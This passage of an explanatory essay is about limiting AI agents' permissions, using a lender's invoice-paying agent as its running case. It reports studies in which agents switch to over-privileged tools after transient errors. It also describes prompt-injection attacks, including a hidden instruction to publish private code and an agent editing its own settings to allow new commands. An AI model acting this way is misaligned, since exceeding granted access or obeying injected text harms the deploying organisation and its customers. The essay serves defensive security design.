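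The main weakness is that the classifier refuses permissions that tasks need. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks missing a needed permission could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that this share should be below 10% and that precision should be at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. No version met both conditions. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the classifier. It left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the trained classifier at the same settings.

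A better classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. The permission to read the database covers both harmless and confidential tables, and it accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. Splitting it would let the lender grant access to only the harmless tables. Noyan also estimated that using a fixed list instead of a prediction to decide which tasks may send external email would cut the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%.

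The rules against combining certain permissions added nothing in the main test, because the classifier never left a forbidden pair in place. If an attacker got past the classifier, the rules would remove between 11.5% and 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and none in the other three. They would also block between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they protect. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission would avoid nearly all these refusals, but Noyan has not tested one.

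The classifier took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics chip and is small enough to run on a company's own machines. Noyan did not measure the running cost. Labelling several hundred tasks would probably cost the lender much more than the computing. The lender might also get worse results than Noyan did, because Noyan's test tasks came from the same six departments as the training tasks.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

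An agent with more access than it needs will often use the extra access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool produced a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

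Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each stayed below 10%.

Most of these choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after a single failure, and in 35 it switched after two. In the invoice example, if the ordinary payment tool is briefly unavailable, the agent might turn to a tool that can pay hundreds of suppliers at once. The invoice gets paid, so nobody notices the risk. But if the agent also misreads the request, it can make hundreds of wrong payments.

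General safety training did not stop agents from choosing tools with more permissions than they needed. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It greatly reduced one small model's harmful behaviour, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically on tool choice worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

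### Permissions that cost something

The lender could instead limit extra permissions with a budget. Under the "elastic least privilege" that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with a few permissions that don't use the budget and borrows others for a limited time. Each borrowed permission uses up the budget at its own rate per minute, and the budget gradually refills. The agent can see these rates and return a permission early. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

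The price of a permission depends on how powerful it is. Reading might count as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. This basic price is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. The price is 1.5 times the basic price for an agent that has one of the three, and three times for an agent that has two. An agent with two cannot get the third. Repeated requests also raise the price.

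In the proposal's example, a programming agent has to repair faulty code. Because it has already read untrusted comments, it is charged 1.5 units a minute for permission to read the code. Adding permission to write brings it closer to the forbidden combination, so the charge for both is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrows both for 20 minutes, it is charged 240 units. If it reads first and then borrows write access for six minutes, the total is only 93 units, including the extra charge for a second request.

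The example also includes an attack, in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private code repositories before the price becomes too high, but the ban on the third element, not the price, stops it from publishing them. Pricing limits how much an agent can reach and for how long, so it offers little protection against a leak that takes only seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work.

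The lender's finance agent would break the ban because it reads an outsider's invoice, handles confidential records and makes a payment, which is the full combination the ban forbids. The lender could instead have one agent extract the invoice number and amount, use ordinary software to check them against the order, and let a second agent pay without seeing the invoice.

These figures come from an illustrative simulation. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) began to address the separate question of whether agents respond to prices at all. The study repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. There was no budget, so the agents could ignore the labels.

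The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response times did not reduce them. But the agents often only delayed the choice, trying each ordinary tool once and then using a powerful one, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Adding an instruction to use minimal permissions and retry first helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, one large Qwen model completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% with neither. Five of the eight models completed less than a third of the tasks without a powerful tool under every arrangement.

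Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only about 20% of the tasks without labels or instructions, mostly because it stopped after each ordinary tool had failed once.

The second study also found much lower rates for two of the first study's models. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 12.9% of tasks, compared with 55.9% in the first study, and DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 18.6%, compared with 31.8%. If the new figures replaced the old ones, four of the 11 agents would exceed 30%, instead of six. Agents do tend to make over-privileged choices, but how often depends a lot on the model and the test, and developers have since released newer models.

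### Eleven attacks and five principles

Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on real agent products, including coding assistants, a browser agent and an office assistant. Most relied on prompt injection through a message, a web page or a file, and the attackers needed little technical skill. The researchers compared each attack with five established principles of computer security. One is least privilege, and the other four are:

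- **Tamper resistance.** An attacker cannot change the parts of the system that enforce the rules.
- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every attempt to use something, with no way around the check.
- **Secure information flow.** Private data goes only where it should, and text from strangers does not control sensitive actions.
- **The human weak link.** Attackers often deceive people instead of breaking software, and they can deceive agents in similar ways.

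By their account, six of the eleven attacks violated least privilege, but all eleven violated secure information flow. Tighter permissions would therefore have helped in about half the cases and left the others partly or wholly unsolved.

Limiting an agent's permissions to its task may not prevent leaks, because the task may need both private data and a way to send something out. A finance agent might need Halden Print's account number to make a payment and an email tool to send a receipt. Each permission is reasonable, but the agent could email the account number to a stranger. A list of permitted tools does not prevent this, because it doesn't restrict what the agent does with the data it can access.

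The usual way to protect the account number, labeling it confidential and tracking it through the system, works badly with language models. When a model reads five documents and writes a sentence, nobody can tell which of them influenced it, so the sentence has to carry the labels of all five. Before long, nearly everything is labeled confidential and the labels are useless. For now, the lender's best protection is to keep the account number away from the model, as the payment tool in the invoice example does.

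An agent's permissions should be stored where the agent can't edit them, as one of the attacks shows. A coding agent could edit its own settings file, so an attacker's instructions could make it add new commands to the list it was free to run.

### When harmless permissions combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) objects that least privilege applies to one agent at a time. Suppose the lender divides its finance work between two agents. The records agent reads suppliers' emails and updates their bank details, but it cannot pay anyone. The payments agent pays approved invoices to the account on file, but it cannot read email or change an account. Neither has more access than its job requires. A fraudster posing as Halden Print then emails the records agent new bank details. The records agent updates the account, and the payments agent sends €1,200 to the fraudster.

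Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents. The company first draws its systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both and *F* is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Resources in different divisions are therefore the farthest apart.

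The next step is to record the links between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel records a link when the distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the abilities of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. The design passes if no agent's effective autonomy is too wide, somebody has authorised every link, and no linked agents can manipulate an approval or connect areas that company policy keeps apart.

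In one of Parisel's examples, one agent supplies the evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to release something to the first. Their resources are in the finance and engineering departments, which belong to the same division, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22. This reaches the threshold, so the method flags the pair, which a review of each agent's permissions could easily have missed.

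The method would not flag the lender's two agents at the same threshold. Everything they use belongs to the finance department, so the distance is at most 2 × 2^−5, or about 0.06. Parisel leaves such close connections to ordinary access controls. The lender could lower the threshold, but would then have many more links to review. The measure seems most useful for connections between departments, which nobody may be responsible for checking. It assumes the worst case for every link, and Parisel illustrates it with an invented company. For the fraud in the example, a simpler remedy is to have an employee phone the supplier on a known number before any change of bank details takes effect.

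### Who should set the limits

The lender often can't impose all these limits itself, because other companies make the agent and run the computers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide up the work in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes least privilege the first of ten principles and gives each party different duties:

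- **Developers of agents** should tie permissions to the current task, not to the agent's lasting identity, and decide which actions are always out of bounds. They should also build in checks before each use of a tool, and limits on how often an agent can call one.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that put agents to work, should adapt the permissions to their own circumstances and require fresh authorisation for anything outside them. They should not let an agent run with excessive access to the machine it runs on.
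- **Cloud platforms** should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Whoever controls the product that people use should enforce the isolation. That would be the agent's maker if the lender bought a finished finance agent, or the lender and its cloud company if the lender assembled the agent itself. Restrictions on file access and network access both matter, because an agent that can reach the network can send out any file it can read.

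Least privilege for agents is sensible guidance, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as a baseline that several governments recommend, not an enforceable regulation. European banks are a partial exception because rules under DORA already apply the principle to their systems in general. Limiting permissions is also less convenient than granting them freely. The Consensus quotes Huawei's cloud business warning customers who install agents "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

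### Refused work and the labour of writing rules

Employees complain about missing permissions but seldom about unnecessary ones, so over time a company tends to loosen its limits.

Suppose the lender's agents handle 200 tasks a day, and Noyan's system stops 23% of them because the agent lacks a permission. Somebody would have to deal with 46 tasks a day. At two minutes each, that would take about an hour and a half, and a person who grants 46 permissions a day may soon stop reading the requests.

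Written rules are more exact, but Christodorescu and colleagues consider writing them an unsolved problem, because the person giving an agent its task may know nothing about security. They suggest that a language model could help by prompting users to fill gaps in their instructions. Someone would still need to check the model's suggestions, because it can write a bad rule that reads well.

The lender doesn't need a rule for every kind of task. If it has 40 kinds and each rule takes four hours to write and test, covering them all takes 160 hours. Covering the ten most common kinds takes only 40 hours, and if those make up 80% of the work, the classifier would handle the remaining 40 tasks a day. It would stop about nine of them, few enough for one person to examine properly. The lender should also write rules for rare tasks that involve large payments or customers' data.

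The rules need updating as the work changes, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest using the record of borrowed permissions to do this. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the owner considers making it permanent, and if a permanent permission goes unused, the owner considers removing it. The owner should still be able to refuse to make a permission permanent, because frequent use doesn't show that it is safe.

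The case for narrow permissions is strongest for tasks like paying the invoice. The rule is short, the lender can reuse it for every supplier, and even a completely manipulated agent could only pay Halden Print the €1,200 it was owed. An agent that investigates why loan applications have fallen is much harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. The lender could give that agent a copy of the data without customers' names and block its access to the outside world.
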